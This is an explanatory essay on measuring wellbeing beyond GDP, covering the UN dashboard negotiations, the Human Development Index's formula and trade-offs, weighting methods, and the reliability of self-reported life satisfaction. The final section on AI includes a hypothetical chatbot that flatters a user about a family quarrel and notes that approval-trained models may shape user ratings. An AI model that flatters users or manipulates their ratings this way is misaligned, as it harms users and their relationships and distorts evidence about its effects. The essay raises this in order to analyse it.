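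These delays can hide the effects of a new technology. In early 2026 the newest figures dated from 2021 for healthy life expectancy, 2020 for low-birthweight babies and 2019 for fine particles in city air. The data on violence by partners covered only 2018, and the biodiversity series stopped in 2014. All five end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A government that filled in the dashboard when the report came out could not have seen any effect of chatbots in these figures, however large it was.

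The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP sorts its indicators into tiers by how ready they are. The top tier requires an established method and regular data from at least half of all countries. The group seems to have applied this standard loosely, since the 20 indicators it put in that tier include the biodiversity series and the one on partner violence. Life satisfaction and loneliness are also in the top tier, but only because Gallup, a private polling company, surveys more than 140 countries a year. The group wants governments to run their own surveys and rely less on private data.

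The group says that its indicators do not fully capture mental health and that loneliness is only one part of social cohesion. It thinks AI will probably affect every area of the framework, with effects that could be as far-reaching as those of the printing press or the internet. The dashboard's closest measure is the share of young people and adults with computer and communication skills, for which about half of countries have data. The group concedes that this does not fully show how digital opportunities and risks are spread across the population. It proposes a permanent body of experts to revise the indicators as technology changes, but does not suggest how to isolate the effects of AI.

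### The negotiations since May 2026

The president of the General Assembly chose Guyana and Spain to lead the talks among governments, which opened on 7 May 2026 with the presentation of the report. The UN transcript of the meeting records wide agreement that GDP is not enough, but governments wanted the new indicators for different purposes. A group of middle-income countries, including Mexico, Morocco and the Philippines, wanted them to help determine who gets development finance. Countries tend to lose access to grants and cheap loans as their average income rises, even if many of their people are still poor. Canada, Australia and New Zealand thought that other tools already served this purpose and saw the dashboard mainly as a guide for national policy. They also opposed renegotiating individual indicators in the General Assembly and preferred to leave that work to the UN Statistical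 Commission, where national statistical offices meet. They wanted to finish the political talks before a 2027 summit on the SDGs.

Pakistan's delegate objected that the dashboard measures peace only by conflict deaths, and argued that environmental indicators should not hold back countries that had contributed least to global emissions. Pakistan also wanted to know how anyone would interpret and weigh the results if the dashboard was going to influence finance. The complaint about peace is fair, since the group itself calls its five indicators for the foundational principles a partial view and says that no metric can adequately represent abuses such as torture.

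Spain then asked governments and outside organisations for written comments and received more than 160. These fed into an Elements Paper, sent to governments on 4 September. According to the United Nations, the paper points towards a limited set of internationally comparable indicators that countries could adapt. Governments would set the political direction and national statistical offices would do the technical work. On finance, the summary says only that the measures could help inform decisions "over time". Both camps can probably accept this wording because it contains no commitment.

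The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia. Their roadmap starts with detailed discussions of particular themes and leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. As of early December, the UN had announced no further step.

### How much has changed since 1969

*Toward a Social Report*, which Olson's team wrote in 1969, had chapters on health, social mobility, the physical environment, income and poverty, public safety, learning and the arts, and participation and alienation. Most of these have a counterpart in the 2026 dashboard, though social mobility and the arts do not. The team also calculated an early version of healthy life expectancy, based on the years people could expect to live outside institutions and free of illness that kept them in bed.

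The main advance is that the data are better and more countries can use them. Olson's team wrote about one country, whereas the 2026 group could choose from series that already existed for most of the world, and could include life satisfaction, loneliness and unpaid care. Many of its indicators also have an organisation responsible for them, such as the World Health Organization, which produces the figures on healthy life expectancy. Having a responsible organisation helped some American reports survive the 1980s.

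The political request has changed much less. Mondale asked for a law requiring an annual report. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants countries to set up their own dashboards by 2027 and the UN to start publishing an annual report on all countries that year. A General Assembly resolution could endorse this, but such resolutions generally do not bind governments, so each country would still decide whether to take part.

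The dashboard also describes conditions without explaining them, a weakness that Cobb and Rixford saw in the federal volumes. The group leaves much of the analysis to universities and civil society, partly because governments may have a conflict of interest when they judge their own records. This division of labour is sensible, but a similar one in the 1970s left the official volumes without explanations.

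The 2026 proposal therefore improves what countries can measure, but largely repeats the earlier request that governments report on it every year. The 1969 report had no successor. If governments accept the group's timetable, the UN's second annual report would be due in 2028.

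## Can the dimensions of wellbeing be combined into one number?

The hard part of combining several dimensions of wellbeing into one number is deciding how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Even equal weights are a choice about this trade-off. The Human Development Index (HDI) is a useful example because it has just three dimensions and economists have argued about its formula for more than thirty years.

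### How the Human Development Index works

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) first puts each dimension on a scale from 0 to 1:

dimension score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

For life expectancy, the minimum is currently 20 years and the maximum 85, so a country where people can expect to live 72 years scores 52/65, or 0.80. Education combines the average schooling that adults have had, scored out of 15 years, with the schooling that a child entering school can expect, scored out of 18. A country with 9 and 14.4 years scores 0.60 and 0.80, which average 0.70. The UNDP scores income per head on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the score, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. An income of $12,000 scores 0.72.

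Until 2010 the UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the scores for health (H), education (E) and income (Y). Since then it has used the geometric mean:

old index = (H + E + Y) ÷ 3

new index = ∛(H × E × Y)

The country in the example gets 0.74 on both the arithmetic and the geometric mean because its three scores are close together. The two means differ more when a country's scores are uneven. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 ranks above a country that scores 0.65 on everything if we use the arithmetic mean, which is 0.70, but below it if we use the geometric mean, which is about 0.62. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain in one score always makes up for an equal loss in another, whereas under the geometric mean, the gain needed grows as the bad score gets worse.

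Both formulas belong to one family, as da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, explain:

index = ((Hᵖ + Eᵖ + Yᵖ) ÷ 3)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. With a very large negative p, only the lowest score matters. The two countries above tie when p is about 0.32. The value of p expresses how strongly someone objects to uneven development, so nobody can look up the right one.

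### What a year of life is worth

An index that includes both income and life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life expectancy. The price is the extra income per head that would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, calculated that the index's 2010 formula set this price at $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

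These figures follow from the formula. With the geometric mean, the price of a year is

income × ln(income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

In the 2010 data, Zimbabwe had an income of $176 a head and a life expectancy of 47. Its income was so near the minimum of $163 that the logarithm of the ratio between them is close to zero, and so is the implied price of an extra year of life. Under the older rule, which uses the arithmetic mean, an extra year is worth about a tenth of income per head in every country. The last column of the table applies the older rule to the same data.

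| Country | Income per head | Price of a year, geometric mean | Price of a year, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | $0.51 | about $18 |
| Liberia | $320 | $5.51 | about $33 |
| Qatar | $79,426 | about $8,800 | about $8,200 |

The new HDI formula implied a price for a year of life that was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. Ravallion warned that a poor country's HDI could still rise with a little economic growth even if its health system collapsed. William Easterly and Laura Freschi, in NYU DRI's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), recalled that critics had already complained about the old index, when the gap was only 70 to one. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion found that the new formula instead overvalued schooling, pricing an extra year at many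 times what it adds to earnings.

Francisco Rodríguez, who led the UNDP's research on the index, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the critics had misread it. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not how much anyone values those things. On this view, the high price in Qatar shows only that more income adds very little to the capabilities of people who are already rich. He also calculated that the new formula had lowered Africa's average from 64.1 to 62.3 percent of the world average, which he considered a small change.

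The UNDP dropped the arithmetic mean from the HDI because it objected to the fixed rate at which one dimension could replace another. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that the UNDP could not then consistently tell critics that the index's trade-offs were irrelevant. He was right, because a minister who wants to raise the country's HDI will face the same trade-offs whether the index measures capabilities or welfare.

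The economist Marc Fleurbaey has a better defence. *On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) compares each country's score to the wellbeing of one person. An extra year of life adds more to a person's wellbeing if they spend it in comfort, so it's reasonable for a year to add more to Italy's score than to Zimbabwe's. Saving lives in Zimbabwe can still come first, because anyone who combines the countries' scores into a world total should give more weight to the worse off. The UNDP publishes the scores but never combines them, and readers may assume that equal gains in score are equally urgent.

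This explains why the price differs between countries, but it does not justify 51 cents. That figure concerns a choice within Zimbabwe, between shorter lives and slightly higher incomes for the same people. It is so low mostly because the UNDP set the minimum income at the lowest it had observed, which was Zimbabwe's in 2008. Fleurbaey himself argues that the bottom of a scale should be a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. The lowest income in a data set need not be that catastrophic. The UNDP soon changed the minimum to $100, which would raise Zimbabwe's price to about $3.70 on the same data.

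Ravallion preferred an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each score to a power below 1 and then takes the arithmetic mean. It also penalises uneven development, but the price of a year falls less steeply as income approaches the minimum. With a power of one half, Zimbabwe's price on the 2010 data would be about $3. A later article, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. It therefore proposes an index that avoids the assumptions behind both problems.

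### How far the rankings move

These disputes would matter less if every reasonable formula ranked countries similarly. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues invented ten countries, gave them figures for carbon emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income, and ranked them by 17 methods. They then compared each ranking with the one from the arithmetic mean, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Thirteen of the other 16 methods scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The geometric mean scored 0.97. The arithmetic mean scored 0.92 when the weight on carbon emissions was raised from 20 to 30 percent and the weights on education and income were reduced. The choice of weights therefore mattered about as much as the choice of formula.

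The two countries with very uneven figures moved most. One had the worst environmental scores, and the other had the worst life expectancy, education and income. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues made these two countries extreme on purpose, and ten invented countries can't show how large the effects would be in real data. But it makes sense that uneven countries would move most, because when health, schooling and income rise together, as they do in most real countries, almost any formula gives a similar order.

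The UNDP also sorts countries into groups, such as low, medium and high human development, and these groups are less stable than the ranks. In a 2011 article in the *Economic Journal*, Hendrik Wolff, Howard Chong and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated how many countries were in the wrong group because of errors in the HDI. They attributed 11 percent to later revisions to the data, 21 percent to changes to the formula, and 34 percent to where the UNDP drew the lines between groups. They recommended that the UNDP stop sorting countries in this way. A small error can move a country near a line into another group even if its rank barely changes, so a donor who gives aid by group could treat two almost identical countries differently.

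### Choosing the weights

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP divides methods for choosing weights into those based on patterns in the data and those based on a view about what matters. The ONS used factor analysis, a method of the first kind, for part of its Health Index. A related technique, principal component analysis, gives the most weight to indicators that vary a lot and move together.

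One objection to setting weights by principal component analysis is that indicators can move together without being important. In an invented dataset, countries with better health and education tended to pollute more, so the analysis gave low pollution a negative weight and ranked the country with the worst environmental scores first. Another technique, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that maximize its own score. The country that came last in life expectancy, education and income got a top score because the method put all the weight on its clean environment.

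Equal weights, as in the HDI, are simple and easy to explain, but their effect depends on the minimum and maximum chosen for each scale. With the UNDP's current limits, in a country that scores the same on health and education, an extra year of schooling for the average adult counts as much as about two extra years of life expectancy. Few people would choose that trade-off if they compared schooling and life expectancy directly, and it would change if the UNDP raised the maximum for schooling from 15 years to 20.

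A third option is to ask experts or hold public consultations. This makes the value judgements explicit, but the answers depend on how the organisers put the question and whom they invite. In multi-criteria mapping, a method that da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe, each participant scores the options and sets the weights in an interview. The results show a range of weights for each criterion, so readers can see where people disagree. Participants can also rule out any option that falls below a limit they set. The interviews take a lot of work and would be difficult to repeat in every country each year.

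Finally, weights can come from people's own preferences. Researchers can ask people how much income they would give up for better health, observe what they actually pay, or estimate how strongly income, health and other conditions are associated with life satisfaction. This approach is appealing because it lets the people whose lives the index describes decide what counts. But people may find such questions hard to answer, and what they pay depends on what they can afford. The strength of a condition's association with life satisfaction may not reflect its importance to people. Even if researchers could measure preferences perfectly, people want different things, so a single set of weights could not match everyone's preferences.

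### When people want different things

Two seemingly obvious principles about wellbeing conflict. The first is that a person who has more of every good thing than someone else is better off. The second is that people's own preferences settle which of two lives is better for them. Bernt Christian Brun and Bertil Tungodden discussed this conflict in 2004 under the name "indexing impasse", and Fleurbaey has written about it at length.

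Suppose there are two people, Ann and Bob, and only two goods, income and health, with health scored from 0 to 10. Ann would give up $4,000 of income for one more point of health, while Bob would give up only $1,000.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First situation | $30,000, health 5 | $28,000, health 4 |
| Second situation | $22,000, health 7 | $24,000, health 8 |

1. In the first situation Ann has more income and better health than Bob, so by the first principle she is better off than he is.
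2. Ann considers her two lives equally good, because two points of health are worth the $8,000 she loses. By the second principle she is as well off in the second situation as in the first.
3. Bob also considers his two lives equally good, because four points of health are worth $4,000 to him. He too is as well off as before.
4. Since neither has become better or worse off, Ann must still be better off than Bob in the second situation.
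5. But in the second situation Bob has more income and better health than Ann, so by the first principle he is better off than she is.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Better data would not help, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of both people. Brun and Tungodden considered a more cautious rule, which ranks one person above another only when everyone's preferences agree. That rule doesn't help either, since anyone who likes both money and health would agree with steps 1 and 5.

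One solution is to give up the second principle and use the same weights for everyone, as the HDI does. If a point of health counts for $2,000, the index shows Ann losing and Bob gaining between the two situations, though neither would agree.

Fleurbaey prefers to give up the first principle when comparing people with different preferences. His method, equivalent income, starts with a person's actual income and subtracts what the person would pay to bring everything else up to a reference level. If the reference is perfect health, Ann's equivalent income is $30,000 − 5 × $4,000, or $10,000, and Bob's is $28,000 − 6 × $1,000, or $22,000. Both figures stay the same in the second situation, so the contradiction disappears. Giving up the first principle means that Bob counts as better off than Ann even when she is richer and healthier. The justification is that poor health bothers her much more.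 But the result depends on the reference level. If it is 5 instead of 10, Ann's equivalent income is $30,000 and Bob's is $27,000, so Ann counts as better off. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, acknowledges that the need for reference levels is a drawback and recommends "good" or "normal" ones.

### The income-based index and the UN group

In 2026 Benoît Decerf, Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Nora Lustig applied this approach to whole countries in *Beyond GDP: a synthetic index to measure multidimensional progress*. According to the UN group, the index starts with household disposable income per head and adjusts it for inequality. The adjustment raises the figure for countries with less inequality than the median across all countries in a base year, and lowers it for countries with more. The index then lowers the result for each other dimension, such as health or environmental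 quality, in which the country falls short of a benchmark.

Suppose a country has an average household income of $20,000. High inequality might lower this by 10 percent, to $18,000, and poor health by another 15 percent, to $15,300. The result is in dollars, so readers can see what each shortfall costs and argue about it. This is an advantage over the HDI, for which an outside economist had to publish the implied dollar value of a year of life.

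The index also has gaps. If the benchmark is the median, a country that already exceeds it gains nothing on the index from further improvement. The index needs weights that reflect people's preferences, and the group found usable estimates for life expectancy but not yet for several other dimensions. The index describes only the present. Blanchet and Fleurbaey consider an overall measure of sustainability much harder to build, because it would require projections far beyond what statistical offices produce.

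All four authors worked with the UN group, Lustig as one of its chairs, Graham as chief editor of its report, and Decerf and Fleurbaey as advisers on headline indicators. The group still did not agree on a headline number. It presented two illustrations, the full index and a simpler version that adjusts income only for inequality, and recommended that others develop "a limited number" of headline indicators.

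The two illustrations suggest why agreement was difficult. Countries could calculate the simpler one now from widely available data, but it leaves out health and the environment, which were a large part of the reason for going beyond GDP. The fuller one includes them but still lacks many of its weights. Even the simpler one requires a judgement about how much inequality matters, and the group noted that there is no universally agreed way to make that kind of judgement.

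UN-affiliated economists have proposed a different headline number, gross national sustainable development, which their lead author describes in an article for the World Economic Forum (2026). It would combine an improved GDP with an index of material living standards. Countries would report non-material and subjective wellbeing separately. Leaving loneliness and life satisfaction out of the headline number avoids having to set the hardest weights.

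In September 2026, the United Nations found that governments and other contributors still disagreed about whether to have no headline number, a few or just one.

### A dashboard or a headline number

One argument for a single number is that governments have to weigh the dimensions of wellbeing against each other anyway. If incomes rise while health gets worse, someone still has to decide whether to spend the next million on clinics or roads. Fleurbaey argues that officials who make such decisions consistently are already using an index, even if they have never written it down. A dashboard of separate indicators therefore leaves the trade-offs unstated, so voters cannot examine them. A single number also gets attention. *The HDI 2010* (Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, 2011) attributed the popularity of the HDI to its simplicity.

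People who prefer a dashboard reply that an index hides the trade-offs in a formula that few readers will check. The UNDP published the HDI's formula, but most people who followed the rankings did not know that they implied a monetary value for a year of life. The Stiglitz commission found that the weights in composite indices were usually public, but that the value judgements behind them were "seldom made explicit or justified". A minister who sees only a rising total may also miss a serious decline in one part of it. And once a score becomes a target, officials have an incentive to work on whichever part is easiest to improve.

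Fleurbaey's argument depends on officials being consistent, but a government seldom has a single set of priorities. Ministers bargain, and a decision may reflect who had more votes at the time. Even a consistent person may be sure that a year of life is worth more than $500 and less than $500,000 without having an exact figure in mind. That person can still make many decisions without a complete index.

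Baland, Cassan and Decerf combine poverty and mortality by counting a year in poverty as some fraction of a year out of poverty. They assume only that being poor is no worse than being dead, so the fraction can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose people in one country live 70 years on average and 30 percent are poor, while people in another live 60 years and 25 percent are poor. The first country leads by 49 years to 45 if years in poverty count for nothing, and by 70 to 60 if they count in full, so it leads at every fraction in between despite having more poverty. When the researchers compared real countries where one had more poverty and the other had higher mortality, this method settled about a third of the cases. The rest depend on how bad one thinks poverty is.

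Counting methods are another compromise. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) propose a small set of measures for acute poverty, moderate poverty and wellbeing. Like Bhutan's index, these count how many important things each person has or lacks, so income and health don't have to be converted into the same unit. But someone still has to choose the weights and the cut-offs, and a person just below a cut-off counts the same as one far below it.

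Most people in this debate now want both a dashboard and at least one summary index. The European Commission's pilot system, which Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe, pairs two layers of indicators with a set of summary indices. Fleurbaey wants several indices because people disagree about what a good society is. A utilitarian could add up everyone's wellbeing, while an egalitarian would look mainly at the worst off. A libertarian might compare what people earn with what they keep after tax, which would make the middle class look worse off than the poor in some countries. Each index would have its own dashboard to show what had changed. Using several indices is fairer than treating one formula as neutral, but it gives up much of GDP's appeal because governments could quote whichever index had risen.

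### A single score for AI

A single score for AI's value to society would face all of these problems, and the choice of formula would probably matter more than it does for the HDI. Countries with good health usually have good schools and high incomes too, so most formulas produce similar rankings. But AI could easily push outcomes in different directions, for example by raising incomes while making people lonelier.

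Suppose a country scores 0.70 on each of income, health and social connection, and researchers somehow know that deployed AI has raised income and health to 0.85 and lowered social connection to 0.45. The arithmetic mean of the three scores rises from 0.70 to 0.72, while the geometric mean falls from 0.70 to 0.69. Two research groups that agreed on every fact could therefore publish opposite conclusions about whether AI had been good for the country, depending on which mean they used.

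The conflict between Ann and Bob would also arise with AI. A patient who gets a faster diagnosis and a translator who loses work may value income, health and security very differently. A score that uses one set of weights for both could count the translator as better off even though the translator disagrees. A company that chose the weights for its own product could favour whatever the product does best, much as the benefit-of-the-doubt method does for countries.

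One safeguard is to decide in advance which harms no benefit can offset, and to set a minimum standard for each. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend that a country which falls below such a standard get the lowest score and stay in the ranking. If it were dropped instead, some countries might prefer to fail. The same rule would suit AI products, since a company might prefer to have its dangerous product removed from the list.

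Researchers could also publish the separate changes and test whether the overall result stays positive across the range of weights that people hold. If it does, they have good grounds for saying that AI has helped, even without agreement on the exact weights. If it does not, they can report the weights at which the result stops being positive. In the example, with an arithmetic mean, the result is positive only if social connection receives less than 37.5 percent of the total weight. People who disagree about whether AI has helped would then know that they disagree about how much social connection should count.

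## Can people's own reports of wellbeing be compared and trusted?

Ann and Bob disagree about how much income a point of health is worth, but each of them could say how satisfied they are with life. Ann's answer would already reflect how much health matters to her, so nobody would have to choose weights for her. Diener et al. (2018) make this argument for asking people directly. People weigh their circumstances differently depending on their goals, values and culture, and a list of objective conditions cannot reflect those differences.

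Angus Campbell and Philip Converse of the University of Michigan brought self-reports of wellbeing into the social indicators movement. Their book *The Human Meaning of Social Change* (1972) collected research on Americans' attitudes, expectations and values, as a companion to a book on harder data that Eleanor Sheldon had co-edited. *The Quality of American Life* (1976), a national study by Campbell, Converse and Rodgers, examined "the experience of life rather than the conditions of life", a phrase quoted in Land's *An Evidence-Based Approach to the Construction of Summary Quality-of-Life Indices* (2004). Land explains that experts who choose objective indicators are always open to the criticism that nobody has checked whether their choices matter to the people concerned.

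People's experience was only loosely connected to the conditions they lived in, at least between cities. *The Quality of Life in Large American Cities* (Schneider, 2005), a reprint of a paper from the mid-1970s, compared conditions in 15 cities with answers to a 1968 survey that Campbell had helped to run. Washington's robbery rate was about 20 times Milwaukee's, yet the city people lived in explained only 3.1 percent of the variation in overall satisfaction among white residents and 6.7 percent among Black residents. Of the 416 correlations Schneider could compute between conditions and answers, 11 percent were significant at the 10 percent level, about what chance would produce, and roughly half of those ran opposite to the expected direction.

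The study covered only fifteen cities, and we can learn little from a city's robbery rate about the life of a resident who has never been robbed. It therefore shows that city statistics are a poor guide to how residents feel, but not that circumstances don't matter. Land reports that later surveys found people cared about much the same areas of life as the expert panels had picked. He used seven of these areas to build an index of child wellbeing, but he still had to choose how to weight them, and he chose equal weights.

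### The UK's four questions

Survey questions about wellbeing come in three main types, and the four that the ONS has asked since 2011 cover all three. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives the wording. The life evaluation question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" For sense of purpose, people say how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". The two questions on daily feeling are "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" and the same question with "anxious" in place of "happy". People answer on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely".

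The same person can give very different answers to different wellbeing questions. A father who spent the night with a sick child may say that he felt anxious and unhappy yesterday but still finds life very worthwhile. HM Treasury considers life satisfaction questions better for measuring the effects of lasting changes, such as repeated noise, and questions about daily feelings better for brief ones, such as a trip to the cinema.

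There is decent evidence that people's reports of their own wellbeing are informative. Diener, Inglehart and Tay conclude from a review, *Theory and validity of life satisfaction scales*, that ratings stay fairly stable when people's circumstances do, respond when circumstances change, and correlate with evidence other than self-report. But the ratings are noisy. Atkinson reports that when researchers interviewed 285 Americans twice in the 1970s, eight months apart, the correlation between their two scores on an index of general wellbeing was 0.53. Some of the difference between the scores presumably reflected real changes in people's lives. This much noise is tolerable in an average over thousands of people, but it means one person's score is not very reliable.

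### Getting used to things

Suppose a woman loses much of her hearing. Her rating of her life satisfaction drops from 8 to 5, and two years later it has risen to 7. We can't tell from the ratings alone why it rose. She may have learned to live well without good hearing, in which case the 7 is accurate. She may have stopped hoping for things she used to enjoy. Or she may feel no better than when she answered 5, but now compare herself with people who are worse off and so rate the same feeling a 7.

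Reports of wellbeing are hardest to rely on when people have lowered their hopes. Amartya Sen has long objected that people who have adjusted to deprivation may report contentment, and that a government should not take this as a reason to leave them deprived. This is less troubling to someone who thinks wellbeing is simply how people feel, but anyone who agrees with Sen will want to keep objective indicators alongside subjective ones, even if surveys measured feelings perfectly.

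Official figures still show the two kinds of measure moving in different directions. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that a smaller share of people had low life satisfaction than five years before, while people's ratings of their own health had got worse and more young people were out of work and education. The earlier period fell within the pandemic, when many people may have been unusually dissatisfied, so the improvement is weak evidence about adaptation.

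### Correcting for how people use the scale

Two people with the same wellbeing may rate it differently, one at 70 out of 100 and the other at 80. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such differences with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is. Among 3,358 online workers, those who gave higher ratings on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own lives higher.

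The researchers describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher:

person's answer = shifter + stretcher × average respondent's answer

Someone with a shifter of −14 and a stretcher of 1.2 would answer 70 where the average respondent answers 70, but 52 where the average respondent answers 55. Two people can agree at one point on the scale and disagree at another. This helps explain why the correction hardly changed differences in life satisfaction between demographic groups but did change several results for anxiety. People used numbers similarly around the average level of life satisfaction, but less so around the average level of anxiety. The correction changed estimates of inequality most. Allowing for scale use and random error cut the variance of wellbeing by more than half, so a country could look much more unequal in happiness than it is.

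To test the correction, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100. The correction brought these ratings closer to height in feet and inches, which is good evidence that it removes real differences in how people use the scale. But it removes only some of them. They estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all topics, and the rest are specific to one, such as life satisfaction. Asking people to rate grey circles can't show what they mean by a satisfying life. In comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) lists the assumptions the method needs, including that people perceive the calibration items alike.

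Some people answer with only a few round numbers instead of using the whole scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education predicts who does this. Correcting for it helps explain why education had seemed to add little to life satisfaction, or even to reduce it, once income was taken into account.

### Stretching the scale

*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) raised a different objection, that survey answers rank people but don't show how far apart the answers are. The distance between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" could be twice the distance between "pretty happy" and "very happy". Correcting for differences in how people use the scale doesn't solve this problem because, as *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains, the argument already assumes that everyone turns feelings into answers in the same way.

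Suppose 100 people in each of two groups answer as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20 | 40 |
| Pretty happy | 60 | 5 |
| Very happy | 20 | 55 |
| Average if the answers count as 1, 2 and 3 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Average if the answers count as 0, 2 and 3 | 1.80 | 1.75 |

If the steps between answers are equal, group B is happier on average. If the step up from "not too happy" is twice as big as the next one, group A is. Both codings use the same answers and keep them in the same order.

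The reversal is possible because group B has more people at the top and more at the bottom. If it had more at the top and fewer at the bottom, its average would be higher whatever numbers were assigned to the three answers. Even that would not settle the ranking for Bond and Lang, because people who give the same answer may still differ in how happy they are. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve, but then the ranking of the averages is secure only if happiness is spread exactly equally in both groups. In their working paper, Bond and Lang showed that whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a skewed version of it.

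One reply is to compare medians. The median person in group A is pretty happy and the median person in group B is very happy, so group B ranks higher however far apart those answers are. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) recommends ranking groups this way, and *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that many existing estimates can be read as medians. This solves the mathematical problem, but the median would stay the same if the 40 unhappy people in group B became desperate, and they may be the people a government most wants to help.

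Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked instead how much stretching is realistic. They had 1,127 people in Britain and the United States place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, to show how far apart they had meant them to be. The researchers then scored how uneven the gaps were:

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest possible standard deviation

A scale with equal gaps between answers scores 0, and one on which only a single step matters scores 1. Respondents averaged about 0.17, and other ways of measuring how people use the scale gave similar results. By the same formula, the second coding in the table scores 0.33, and the ranking of the two groups reverses at about 0.27. Reversing the ranking would therefore take more distortion than the average respondent showed, although the comparison is approximate because the example has three possible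 answers and the survey had eleven.

Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated about 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60 percent could change sign if any stretching of the response scale was allowed, and about 25 percent could do so under stretching they considered plausible. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were much less likely to change sign. A quarter is a lot for a field whose results governments use, but it is far from enough to justify discarding the field.

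The signs of the effects of unemployment and income were fairly robust, but the size of one effect relative to the other varied substantially even when the response scale was stretched only mildly. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use life satisfaction data to set an index's weights. The surveys can usually establish that losing a job makes people less satisfied, but they are much less reliable for estimating how much money would make up for it.

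### A price for a point of satisfaction

The British government uses such a trade-off anyway. Its unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. The 2021 guidance values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Officials calculate the benefit of a project as

benefit = people × change in life satisfaction × years × £13,000

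If a trial shows that a programme raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 per person per year, or £5.2 million for 1,000 people over the two years. Officials can compare this with the programme's cost. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current rules for appraising public spending, still uses this unit and refers to the earlier guidance for its value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was asked in Parliament in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance and gave no date.

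The guidance openly states that the calculation assumes going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody. HM Treasury also warns that the monetary values are very sensitive to the estimated effect of income on wellbeing. These values are the kind of ratio that Kaiser and Lepinteur found to be fragile. Officials who ask people directly about their satisfaction don't have to weigh health against friendship, but they still need weights to compare satisfaction with money, or one person's gain with another's.

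A study for the water company Anglian Water shows how much the steps between a wellbeing estimate and a monetary value can matter. Researchers estimated that sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by about half a point for six months. For one person, that is worth roughly £3,300 at the standard value, but the guidance gives a figure of £145,220 per property, so most of it must come from further steps in the calculation. Asking customers what they would pay to reduce the risk produced a figure of £101,500. HM Treasury suggests that the two figures may differ because the wellbeing figure is based on actual floods and the customers' figure on imagined ones.

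### When the person answering uses AI

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister. The chatbot tells him he is right, and he feels understood and gives the reply the highest rating. Over the next month, he and his sister stop speaking. His rating was sincere, but it covered only the conversation, and nobody asked his sister for her view. He may never connect the rift with the chatbot's advice.

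HM Treasury's method for valuing wellbeing avoids part of this problem. Researchers ask people about their life as a whole, not what a particular thing has done for them, and then look for statistical relationships between the answers and people's circumstances. For AI, they could ask about life satisfaction first, without mentioning AI, and find out separately how much each person uses it, so the man would not have to judge the chatbot. A simple comparison of users and non-users could still mislead, since some people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely.

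The product can also affect the answer. A company can ask for a rating just after a task has gone well, and it never hears from people who have stopped using the product. Training models on user approval makes this worse, because the ratings then shape the replies that people rate next. A chatbot that people talk to every day might also change what they mean by a 7, for example by repeatedly telling them their lives are going well. Randomly assigning some people to use the chatbot would not remove this effect, because only the users' scale would have changed. Researchers could give both groups calibration questions before and after, but these would miss a change specific to how people rate life satisfaction.

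The table compares four sources of evidence about how AI affects its users.

| Source | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the app | Immediate reactions to particular replies | The company chooses the moment, and people who have left are missing |
| Independent surveys | How life is going, including for people who quit or never started | Small effects are hard to detect, and users may come to read the scale differently |
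| Reports by others | Harm that the user doesn't notice or mind | Relatives and colleagues see only part of the user's life and have their own interests |
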